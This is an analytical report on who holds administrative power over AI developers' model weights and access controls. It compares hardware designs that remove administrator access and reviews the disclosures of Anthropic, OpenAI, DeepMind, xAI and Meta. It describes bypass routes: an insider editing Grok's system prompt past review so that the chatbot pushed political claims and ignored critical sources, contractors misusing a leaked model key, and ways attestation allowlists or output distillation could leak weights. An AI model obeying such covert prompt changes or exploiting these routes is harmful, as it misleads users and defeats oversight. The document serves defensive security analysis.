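In May and June 2023, a hacking group that had a Microsoft signing key from 2016 read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. Its targets included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and it took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, described the group as affiliated with China.

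An identity provider uses such a key to sign the messages that tell other systems who has logged in. Anyone who holds the key can create those messages for any user, without the identity provider's involvement. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's mail service checked signatures meant it also worked for company and government accounts, and gave access to essentially any mailbox on the service.

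The thieves didn't need to be administrators, create accounts or reset passwords. Microsoft found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system. Requiring a quorum for every change to accounts and groups wouldn't have stopped the thieves, because they didn't need to change any. Systems that accept a stolen key of this kind would probably accept forged logins from two approvers as readily as from one. A developer can limit this danger by having approvers also sign each approval with a key that the identity provider doesn't hold.

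The State Department noticed the theft first. It had written an alert, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual patterns in a log of who opened which emails. Only customers who paid for a premium service could get that log. The identity provider's records were unlikely to show login messages it had never issued, so a company needs logs from the systems people are trying to reach as well as from the login system.

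Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them after that process contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no automatic alert to tell staff how old the active keys were. Because Microsoft feared another outage, a key that let its holder impersonate anybody stayed valid for at least two more years.

Nobody has established who had the opportunity to take the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider when the key was created. In September 2023, it published a probable explanation, but later acknowledged that it had found no evidence for a central part of that explanation. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers got the key, so it couldn't say who belonged to its smallest sufficient group.

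### How many emergency accounts?

More emergency accounts make a lock-out less likely and misuse more likely. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that each custodian independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed. The table compares accounts that one custodian can open alone with accounts that need two custodians. In both cases, each custodian looks after only one account.

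| Arrangement | Misuse | Lock-out |
|---|---|---|
| One account, one custodian | 5% | 10% |
| Two accounts, one custodian each | 9.8% | 1% |
| Three accounts, one custodian each | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Two accounts, two custodians each | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Three accounts, two custodians each | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Three emergency accounts that each need two custodians to open protect better against both lockouts and dishonest custodians than two accounts that each need only one. They require six trustworthy people instead of two, plus someone to keep track of them. Microsoft's minimum of two accounts is sensible for an ordinary business, which is more likely to lock itself out than to employ a dishonest custodian. An AI developer with valuable weights should probably have three accounts, each with two custodians.

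As with quorums, adding more accounts doesn't protect against a fault that affects all of them, such as a new login policy that exempts none of them. The main defence is testing. Microsoft's 90-day drills are one example, and AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test requests that show which approvers still respond. A developer could run its test once a quarter and also the day after any change to the login rules.

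Another defence is a second identity provider that shares nothing with the first. AWS describes a separate recovery organisation of this kind, which keeps backups accessible when an attacker controls the main organisation. The second system's administrators need the same scrutiny as the main system's, but they are easy to overlook because they have nothing to do unless something goes wrong.

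## Can administrative power be removed instead of shared?

A quorum leaves a dangerous action possible but requires more people to agree to it. A developer can sometimes build the system so that nobody can perform the action, which is one way to end the regress described earlier. If a server has no login, administrators can't log in to it even if they all conspire. But some of the people who built the server can usually ship its next version, replace its hardware, or sign the statement that other computers use to check which software it is running. Apple, Google and Amazon have all removed administrative powers from working products, and their designs differ mainly in who keeps these remaining powers and who would notice their use.

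### Destroyed administrator cards

Apple's iCloud Keychain stores people's passwords. To recover them, a customer logs in to their Apple account, answers a text message and enters a security code. Short codes are easy to guess with enough attempts. If the code were six random digits, an attacker with ten guesses would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, but one with a million guesses could try every code. Anyone who can change the limit on guesses can therefore greatly weaken the protection of every record.

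Apple enforces the limit on recovery attempts in a cluster of hardware security modules (HSMs). According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, each HSM separately checks how many attempts the customer has made, and a majority must agree before the cluster releases a record. Apple's support staff can grant more attempts after several failures, but the tenth failure destroys the record. These rules are part of the HSMs' firmware. Apple says the administrator cards needed to change the firmware no longer exist, and any attempt to alter it makes the cluster delete its private key. CircleID's *Does Apple Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question* (2016) reported that Apple had put the cards through a blender.

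The evidence for this comes mostly from Apple's own account. CircleID relied on a talk by Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, and Apple's description mentions no outside witness. It is hard to prove afterwards that nobody kept a spare card, because inspecting the HSMs wouldn't reveal one. Independent witnesses and cameras would have helped, as they do at the DNS root key ceremonies.

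Apple can still buy new HSMs, load different firmware and ask customers to enrol again. The design already notifies customers whose cluster has deleted its key and lets them re-enrol. Apple also writes the software on the phone, which presumably decides which clusters to trust. A dishonest group at Apple could therefore weaken the rules for future records, but not open old ones. If a quorum had controlled the firmware, enough corrupt members could have opened both old and future records.

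CircleID also considered keeping one copy of the cards in the safe of Apple's chief executive and another in the FBI director's, but was sceptical. If the cards are destroyed, no court or spy can obtain them, although a government could still press Apple to build a weaker replacement.

### Firmware that needs the owner's passcode

Phone makers can't simply destroy the means of changing their firmware, because the chip that checks the owner's passcode may need security updates. The chip normally accepts any firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Willden (2018) explained in *Insider Attack Resistance* that manufacturers had protected their signing keys by severely restricting who could use them. This left a few employees exposed to coercion, which Google considered a risk to them and to its customers.

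On the Pixel 2, Google therefore made the security chip refuse new firmware unless someone enters the owner's passcode. Staff can force an update, for example when they refurbish a returned phone, but this wipes the secrets that decrypt the owner's data. According to *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (Mayrhofer, 2019), the Pixel 3's chip has two slots for firmware and holds the new version in the inactive one until someone enters the correct passcode. Even a thief whose accomplice can sign firmware for Google can't use a malicious version to get at the data on a stolen phone.

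Google's engineers still write every version, though, and the owner has no practical way to examine one before entering her passcode, which she does several times a day anyway. A malicious version that reached the phone while she was still using it could probably take effect. The passcode rule mainly protects phones that their owners no longer have.

It also covers only the security chip. For the phone's main operating system, Mayrhofer, then Google's director of Android platform security, relied on transparency. The phone can produce a signed statement with a fingerprint of its system software, which anyone can compare with the version Google publishes. Both accounts come from Google employees. Google only "strongly recommended" in the Android 9 rules that other manufacturers resist insiders in this way, though it expected to require this later.

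The owner's veto works because she has a secret that Google lacks and data she doesn't want to lose. An AI developer owns its model weights, so no outsider is in the same position. If one of the developer's executives held the passcode, the company would have another administrator.

### Servers without a login

AWS rents out virtual servers, and since early 2018 it has built the machines that run them on a design called Nitro. AWS says that nobody can log in to a Nitro machine, read the memory of a customer's virtual server, or read the customer's encrypted storage. Even its most privileged staff can maintain the machine only by sending a limited set of commands, and the system logs each one.

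AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how the hardware supports this. Separate cards inside each machine handle its network and storage. One of them checks the firmware before the main processors can start, and a machine goes out of service if its controlling firmware has changed. The hypervisor, the program that divides a machine among customers, has no network connection and no way for a person to type commands.

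AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to examine seven claims about this design. Redford and Kuan (2023) concluded in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* that the design fully supported all seven. They found no emergency procedure for getting around the protections. Quotas limit how many machines an operator can affect in a given period, so a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

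Redford and Kuan based their review on interviews with Nitro engineers and on AWS documents. They did no hands-on testing and excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the cards and physical security. They also wrote that they could not confirm that the machines match the design. Their review is good evidence that AWS planned to have no way in, but it is weak evidence that AWS succeeded.

The remaining power belongs to the AWS teams that write the firmware. They can replace the software on the cards, and the whole hypervisor, while customers' programs are running, and the customers will hardly notice. AWS accepts only signed updates. Redford and Kuan judged that the development process would stop a malicious developer from adding unauthorised functions, but they did not say how many people would have to conspire to add them.

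Removing the login can still reduce the risk a great deal. Suppose 300 operators can each log in alone, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one is corrupt is about 26%. If the company removes the login, and the only route left is a malicious update that requires two corrupt members of a 30-person engineering team, the chance falls to about 0.04%. However, if another person can sign an update without the team, that person adds another 0.1%, more than the risk from all 30 engineers.

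Nitro also doesn't, by itself, restrict the customer's own administrators. An AI developer that rents these servers may be well protected against Amazon's staff while a dozen of its own employees have root privilege on the virtual servers that hold its weights. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests that customers build virtual servers that their own staff can't log in to either. The customer has to choose to do this, and someone on its staff has to decide what those servers will contain.

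### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI models for requests that are too demanding for a phone, and is meant to keep Apple's own staff from seeing those requests. Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes servers with no debugging tools, no general-purpose log and no remote shell, which administrators usually use to type commands into a distant machine. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and staff can't load anything else while a server is running. Staff receive only a fixed set of measurements and log entries that Apple has reviewed in advance.

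PCC goes further than Nitro in letting outsiders check these claims. Apple records a fingerprint of every release in a public log, and nobody can delete an entry without being noticed. Before a phone sends a request, it gets an attestation from the server, which is a statement signed by the server's hardware that identifies the software running on it. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers whose software matches an entry in the log can read it. Apple's engineers can still ship a version that records people's requests, but they would have to list it publicly first.

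Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of listing it in the log, or when a newer version is available, whichever is sooner. A bad release could therefore do harm for weeks before any outsider could examine it. The log makes the release hard to hide afterwards, which should be a stronger deterrent to a company with a reputation to protect than to a spy.

The hardware has its own checks. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components at the factory, and several of its teams examine each server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for the server, and phones refuse servers without one. An outside company relays the requests to hide their origin. An attacker who wanted to use a person's internet address to steer their requests to a compromised server would therefore have to subvert both Apple's equipment and the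 relay. This shares a little power with an outsider, though one that Apple chooses.

Researchers have had more material to examine for Apple's Private Cloud Compute than in the other cases. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reported that outside auditors and some researchers had early access to the materials. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offered up to $1,000,000 for the most serious kind of flaw. Before the launch, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) noted that the cryptographer Matthew Green found it unclear which machine-learning programs Apple would release. Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of their source code, so a subtle flaw could be hard to find.

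Apple also writes the phone software that checks the attestations. It could in principle ship an update that makes phones trust servers missing from the log. Researchers study phone updates closely, so Apple would risk discovery. But customers rely on one company to build the server, run the log and write the program that checks one against the other.

### What removal costs

Each design gives up something that administrators normally rely on.

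| Design | Who can still change it | What its owner or users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's keychain HSMs | Nobody, for existing records; Apple, by building a new cluster | Apple can't repair the firmware, and ten wrong codes destroy a record |
| Google's security chip | Google, once someone enters the owner's passcode | Without the passcode, an update erases access to the data |
| Amazon's Nitro servers | AWS engineers, through signed updates | Staff can't investigate some faults on the affected machine |
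| Apple's PCC | Apple, through a publicly listed release | Staff have no shell or general-purpose log during an outage |

AWS acknowledges that when a rare fault can't be investigated in place, its staff have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware, which takes longer. It also says it has to test its systems more thoroughly before release because it can't log in later to fix a mistake.

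The losses are bearable when a system does one small job that rarely changes. Apple's HSMs compare a code and count failures, and there is little reason to change how they count. Even if the cluster deletes its key, customers who still have a working device with their passwords on it can enrol again. An AI developer that destroyed its only means of decrypting a model could not recover so easily. A backup would give its custodians some of the power that had been removed, as HSM backups do.

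A research cluster is a much worse fit, because researchers change its programs all day and need to see what went wrong when one fails. Suppose that examining a new version properly takes two people a day each. One release a month would take 24 working days a year, but 50 changes a day would take 100 people working full-time. The developer would probably let researchers approve their own changes instead, and then anyone who could run a new program next to the weights could run one that copies the weights.

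Redford and Kuan noted another reason why removal suits AWS. In some organisations, a few administrators naturally end up with full access to many systems, including the ones that control access to the rest. AWS could avoid this because its employees have no business reason to read customers' data. Researchers at an AI developer do have a reason to work with the weights, so they will object in good faith to each restriction. Removing administrative power is better suited to the approval software, which changes slowly.

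### Attestation on AI chips

Encryption protects weights in storage, but it doesn't protect them from someone with root privilege on the server that runs the model. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that access by running programs in a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. Manufacturers now offer this for ordinary processors and for accelerators, the chips that run AI models.

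A developer could store the model's weights in encrypted form. When a server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in a protected area of memory and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A separate key service verifies the signature and checks that the fingerprint is on a list of approved programs. If both checks pass, the service sends the decryption key into the protected area, where the approved program decrypts the weights and runs the model. An administrator with root privilege on the rest of the machine sees only encrypted memory.

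This arrangement moves the administrative power to whoever can edit the list. That person could write a program that copies the weights, add its fingerprint to the list, and start it on a genuine server. The attestation would be accurate, because it identifies the software but doesn't establish that the software is safe. The list and the key service therefore need at least as much protection as the list of approvers in the two-approver rule.

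The signed statement can also be false or incomplete. Apple assumes that an attacker with physical access and enough expertise could defeat some of a server's hardware protections and extract data during processing. If such an attacker obtained the key that signs attestations, they could sign a statement for software the machine wasn't running. Programs can also leak information indirectly, for instance through how long an operation takes. A fingerprint taken at startup may miss later changes. Trail of Bits has demonstrated attacks that alter machine-learning software while it runs, including one that swaps a model's weights as the model loads.

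*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among the areas it considers. It warns that a system may depend on dozens of components, and that compromising any one of them could expose the weights. There is no common standard for checking attestations from different manufacturers' chips. The hardware vendor also tends to control the underlying keys, so a developer that locks out its own administrators may end up relying on the vendor's.

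In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and NVIDIA accelerators. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company supplements confidential computing there with a permanent ledger of the hardware and, for parts that could leak users' data, attestation based on at least two independent vendors. The protection from using two vendors depends on what each one vouches for. If each vendor's signing key has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, and both must vouch for the same part, the chance that a forger has both keys is 0.01%. But if one vendor vouches for the processor and the other for the accelerator, and the data passes through both, one compromised key may be enough, and the risk is about 2%.

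Apple still decides which software its devices will trust on Google's machines. In June it said the new version would get its full protections gradually over a summer preview. The launch shows that a large company is willing to run important AI services this way, but the stated aim is to protect users' requests, while a developer may worry most about theft of the weights.

For AI developers, Gekker and colleagues describe joint work by Microsoft and OpenAI, and by Amazon and Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the servers that answer customers' requests. They say the gap between demonstrations and production systems remains large, and that most current work leaves out training. An earlier survey by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, found that experts considered confidential computing and the management of keys for weights highly important, but doubted that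 $10 million over two years would achieve much. Only 53 people took part, and each rated only a few areas, so the survey is weak evidence of exactly how difficult the problem is, but it does suggest that one developer's security team is unlikely to solve it as a side project.

### A sealed device for the weights

The secure weight module is a proposal to make the protected area much simpler. It would be a tamper-resistant device that stores a model's weights and runs the model inside. In the design that Gekker and colleagues outline, the device has no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that someone could use to copy the weights. The weights sit in memory that accepts them only once, and fixed circuits separate them from the area that handles requests and answers. A separate monitor checks for invalid operations. The module resembles an HSM, except that it would contain something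 close to a full AI accelerator.

A module with no operating system has no root account, so fewer people could interfere with it. Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that a small, fixed design has the properties they want, which is impractical for an ordinary accelerator. But nobody has built a complete module, and Gekker and colleagues think one is probably several years from production. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years just for a casing that would resist a well-resourced government.

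A finished module would still need firmware updates and new keys, so someone would have to be able to supply them. It might also leak the model through its answers, since a customer can train a second model to imitate them. Proposed defences include returning less detail with each answer and adding a little random noise, but nobody has yet proved that these are enough.

The module would do little against misuse that doesn't involve stealing the weights, since an insider could still send it requests. Until a developer can train models inside similar hardware, an administrator of its training cluster could also copy the weights before anyone loads them into a module.

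## What have AI developers disclosed about their administrators?

Outsiders can't inspect a developer's access-control system, so they must rely on what the company publishes. To estimate the smallest sufficient group, they would need to know who may access the model weights, who may change the access rules, and which people or offices administer the system. The large developers have published a fair amount about access to weights, much less about changes to the rules, and almost nothing about who the administrators are.

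Anthropic has published the most about its administrators, so critics have the most to fault. A company with weaker controls can look better by describing fewer of them.

### Two-party control at Anthropic

In its 2023 proposal, Anthropic described two-party control as a design in which nobody has standing access to critical production systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets access for a limited time. Anthropic thought that even young companies without large budgets could adopt this design. It suggested that governments require two-party control from the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from. The proposal covers how one employee checks another, but not who would maintain the system that handles the requests.

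Anthropic published more detailed plans in October 2024, and the web page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes them, described as non-binding. Anthropic planned to introduce several clearance levels and to build research tools that work without direct access to the weights. It also planned to require engineers to define new production infrastructure in code, with the Security team reviewing any changes, and to have an Executive Risk Council oversee the security programmes.

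If the Security team's review covered the approval system, an engineer elsewhere in the company who wanted to weaken that system would have needed an accomplice in Security or a careless reviewer. The review would have done less to restrain the Security team's own members, who might review each other's changes.

The May 2025 report describes Anthropic's controls on access to model weights. An employee who needs the weights first authenticates with a physical security key, which stops a thief who has only a password. The employee then writes a justification, so that anyone who later reads the log can compare the stated reason with what the employee did. A second party must authorise the request when the employee makes it, which rules out blanket advance approvals. The permission expires automatically.

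Anthropic didn't explain who qualifies as the second party. An outsider can't tell from the report whether a manager may ask someone who reports to her for approval, how many people are on the list of possible approvers, or who can edit that list.

Besides the additional reviews and designated owners mentioned earlier, it discloses that every change to the enforcing code must carry a cryptographic signature identifying its author, and that Anthropic's model Claude helps review routine changes. A signature makes it harder to alter the code under a colleague's name, though the people who manage the signing keys and review settings could presumably still do it.

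Anthropic's list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Most large companies have exceptions, and few mention them in public. A person who can exempt a storage location from two-party control is as powerful as a person who can edit the rule. Anthropic didn't say how many exceptions it had or which office approves them. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles, but that figure doesn't show how many of them are administrators.

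### A control for people outside the standard's scope

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard doesn't cover "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has or can request access to systems that process model weights. This definition includes everyone who uses two-party control. The control applies to these people, but the standard doesn't claim that it is strong enough to stop them.

Anthropic said it excluded some other attackers because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. This is plausible for a government that has its own weapons programme and sets out to recruit an employee. It doesn't apply to an administrator acting alone, who has no such programme and might gain a lot from an unrestricted model. Anthropic gives no separate reason in the footnote that excludes sophisticated insiders. The most likely reason is that it is very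 hard to protect weights from the people who work on them every day.

In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it still did not protect its weights against sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and said that no other frontier developer did either, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a 186-page document.

The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including two-party approval and limits on outgoing data. Two others apply directly to administrators. People with privileged cloud accounts have to authenticate again every hour, and the network blocks privileged operations from unapproved locations. These measures help against a thief who has taken over an administrator's session from abroad, but they don't stop a dishonest administrator, who can authenticate again at her own desk.

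Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and did not identify which six controls have them. If every control were equally likely to have a caveat, there would be a 60% chance that two-party approval has one. Any such caveat might be trivial, or it might exempt a particular group of engineers from the second approval.

### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

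Anthropic runs its models partly on the machines of other companies, whose staff have some of the powers listed at the beginning. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are corporations, so the promise would cover a team at any of them, even though that team might already have access to the machines that hold the weights.

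The reply from Anthropic's side was that such people are insiders. The policy defines insiders by their access to systems that process weights and does not mention their employer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also defines insiders broadly. On this reading, a data-centre engineer at a cloud provider is a sophisticated insider and therefore out of scope.

The critic answered that almost nobody outside Anthropic would read the word that way. It would exclude hundreds of people who don't work for Anthropic, some of whose employers compete with it. Access to a system that processes weights is also different from permission to read them. A technician may be allowed to replace a faulty part in a server but forbidden to copy anything from it. If the technician copies the weights anyway, most people would call it theft by an outsider.

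Anthropic does not explicitly say whether its definition of insiders includes suppliers. It attached the definition to the phrase "internal employees" in the list of groups it protects against, which favours the critic, but the definition itself covers anyone with access, which favours the reply.

How many of a cloud provider's staff could reach a model's weights depends on the hardware. Amazon says its operators have no way to log in to its Nitro servers. Other hardware may give operators more access. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including role-based access, code review by several people, audit logs and protection against their own insiders. Anthropic can require these controls by contract, but the provider's administrators still run them.

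Smaller suppliers can hold some of this power too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for work nobody had assigned. They had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. The contractors could use the models but not copy the weights, so a rule on copying would not have applied to them.

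### What changed in Anthropic's 2026 policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation is that by the time AI systems can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on employees "up to and including the company's CEO", as well as on the most privileged technical staff.

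The new recommendation focuses on administrators, whom the 2025 standard left out, and comes closer to addressing them directly than any other passage in Anthropic's policy. But Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own. It promises to require a strong argument along these lines if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A company in a close race would rarely have such evidence.

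Anthropic's plan relies more on monitoring people than on restricting them. The company wants "eyes on everything", meaning that it would log all critical development work centrally and use AI systems to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for moving toward this. The company considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so a delay of a few months could matter. The roadmap's targets are public goals that Anthropic can revise, not firm commitments.

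Central records would make it much easier to notice an administrator who changes the list of approvers and restores it overnight. They would also concentrate control over logs. Someone has to decide which activities count as critical, set what the AI searches for, and receive the alerts. The public roadmap doesn't assign these jobs. If the person who does them can also alter the records, one corrupt employee could hide activity that today might leave traces in several separate systems. All full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, so honest staff have a chance to spot a gap, but a dishonest employee can also learn the plans.

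Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists candidates for ambitious security research that the company was considering in February 2026. They included continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles and a trial in which everyone, including researchers, would work with models through a controlled interface and never handle the raw weights. This restriction could have greatly reduced the number of sophisticated insiders, though the people who ran the interface would still have been among them.

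In April, Anthropic chose two different projects, including a small-scale research environment under extreme security. By May, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but in October it reported a working prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

The other project checks that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic reported in October that its prototype runs on real traffic and that it now signs all internal traffic to and from its models. The check can reveal some misuse even if no weights are stolen. If an insider secretly replaced a model with a retrained version, its outputs would fail the check. The check would not catch an insider who used the approved model for a forbidden purpose, and whoever controls the signing keys and the list of approved weights could probably defeat it.

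Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) lists the results of a security drive that began in April. The company had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and had begun automatically reviewing changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Three years after Anthropic proposed that nobody should have standing access to critical systems, some people and programs evidently still had it. The remaining accounts may include those of administrators who keep the systems running and services that load the weights.

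Anthropic didn't publish the number of accounts before or after the reduction, so the announcement is hard to judge. If 200 people had standing access and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one was corrupt would be about 18%. Reducing the group to 180 would lower that chance only to about 16%, while reducing the group to 20 would lower it to 2%.

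Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees implementation, approves decisions about developing and releasing models, and handles reports of violations. Employees who want to report the officer can go to a board member. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance.

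*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of the rewritten policy, objected that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so everything depends on trust. This is largely right, although changes need board approval, so one executive can't make them alone. But changing the policy doesn't change anyone's permissions. The people who can change permissions work further down the organisation, and Anthropic has not published who they are, which office they report to, or how many of them are needed to change the two-party rule.

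### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2024 account of AccessManager, described earlier, covers access to weights in about as much detail as Anthropic's report. It also mentions the policies that determine who the approvers are, but not who writes those policies.

If OpenAI keeps these policies in its infrastructure code, where changes need multi-party approval, changing the approvers takes at least two people. If administrators edit the policies through a settings page, one person may be enough. Both arrangements are common, and OpenAI's description fits either.

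OpenAI took steps in 2026 to reduce standing access and expand its security logs. Anthropic's measures had similar aims, and neither company published numbers.

The OpenAI job notice mentioned earlier is the only public document that describes the team running the access-control system at any of these companies. One of the new manager's tasks was to make emergency access a rare exception, which suggests that people were using it more often than OpenAI wanted.

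OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, names an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board committee that oversees them. These bodies decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Like Anthropic's officer, they have formal authority over the system, but a person with root privilege on the approval server could change its rules without consulting them.

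### Google DeepMind

The 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues describes a team that continuously supervises access to the model infrastructure. This is useful because the people who watch the access need not be the ones who grant it. The paper does not specify whether the team can revoke a permission or can only report it and depend on someone else to act. It also does not specify whether the team's members have the same managers as the people they watch.

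Google has published more than any other developer about changes to the controls, though not with AI models in mind. Its review rules for production software, described earlier, exempt some machine-learning code, which other controls cover. Outsiders can't tell whether the clusters that train its Gemini models follow the stricter review rules, the other controls, or some of each.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* matches dangerous capabilities with recommended security levels on a scale developed by RAND. Each level describes which attackers the company should be able to resist, from amateurs to the most capable governments. Two developers could aim for the same level and still differ in how many employees can change their approval rules. The framework refers decisions about safeguards to internal councils and, like other developers' frameworks,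 doesn't identify an administrator.

### xAI and the change to Grok's instructions

The most instructive case of a bypassed control on changes comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and involved a system prompt rather than model weights. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and it partly determines how xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers users of the social network X. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change what Grok tells millions of people without retraining the model.

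On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI announced the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that the person had circumvented its existing review process for such changes.

xAI did not name the person or explain which power they had used. They may have had permission to skip the review, control over the servers that load the prompt, or a colleague who approved the change without reading it. These possibilities call for different remedies. In the first two, the smallest sufficient group for changing Grok's instructions had one member, whatever the review process required.

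It was the second such episode in three months. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking for confirmation. That incident gave the company a clear reason to check who could change the prompt on their own.

xAI promised three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The added checks are the only one of these that would prevent a change. Their strength depends on who administers them, which xAI did not disclose.

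Outsiders can check Grok's published prompts for suspicious instructions, but this only works if the published text matches the text on the servers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute enforces such a match. Grok has no comparable safeguard, so an employee who could change the running prompt might leave the published one unchanged. The monitoring team might still notice, as users did in May when a political message appeared in answers about baseball, but a subtler change could last much longer.

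xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) aims for security that would stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. It gives little detail about how employees obtain access to the weights, and it doesn't cover who could change those arrangements.

### Meta

Meta has published the weights of many of its Llama models. Those weights are no longer secret and no administrator can recall them, so for these models the important administrative power is the power to decide what to release.

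Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) covers models that the company considers too dangerous to release. At the "high" level of risk, Meta would limit access to a core research team. At the "critical" level, it would stop development, allow access only to a small number of experts, and protect the model against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The framework doesn't explain who would choose the experts, who would maintain the access list, or how Meta would keep its infrastructure administrators out. In practice, everyone with root privilege on the machines that store the model would also have access.

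The table sets these disclosures side by side.

| Company | Access to weights | Changes to the controls | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Physical key, justification, second approval, expiry | Extra review for some code; who edits the approval rule is undisclosed | An officer for the policy; no office for the access system |
| OpenAI | More than one approval, expiry | Several approvals for infrastructure code; unclear for approval policies | An identity and access team, known from a job notice |
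| Google DeepMind | A team supervises access | Reviewed policies for production software; unclear for model training | An unnamed team; councils for the safety framework |
| xAI | A general security goal | Review of Grok's prompt, which someone circumvented | No office for the access system |
| Meta | A small group, for the most dangerous models | Undisclosed | No office for the access system |

### What outside graders look at

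Several organisations grade developers' safety work. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, publishes an *AI Safety Index* with letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well each company's framework identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how the company governs the process. Both rely heavily on published documents. Neither has a category for how many people could change the access rules, so a company could earn a good grade even if one engineer can switch off its two-approver rule.

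Outside graders can't easily make up for companies' failure to disclose their administrators. Marking every company down for it would barely distinguish one company from another, and giving credit for each control a company describes would reward long documents.

Auditors can learn more about a developer's administrators than the public can. Anthropic held several security certifications in 2025, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an outside auditor tests whether a company's chosen controls worked over a period of months. Such an auditor can ask for the list of administrators and check whether former employees are still on it. But the detailed report normally goes only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential. The auditor also tests only the controls the company chose, and these may not include restrictions on its chief administrator.

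Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether those procedures were effective. Different reviewers may examine the company's risk reports with almost nothing redacted, so they could read the six caveats withheld from the public. Anthropic has to arrange this only when a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. These reviewers' listed tasks include judging whether the redactions are reasonable, but not counting the people who can change the controls.

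They could add that count fairly easily. A reviewer with access to the configuration could report, for example, that changing the approval rule for the weights takes at least two people, or only one, and that eleven people can take part. An attacker would learn something from these figures, but far less than from a list of names. A developer embarrassed by them could change the configuration before the next review.

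## Can a company's leaders overrule its administrators?

Technical power over the approval rule for the weights is the ability to change it, while authority is the right to order the change or to dismiss anyone who refuses to make it. A reviewer who reports that changing the rule takes two people has measured technical power. A chief executive with no account on the approval server and no idea how it works can still change the rule if the two administrators do what she tells them.

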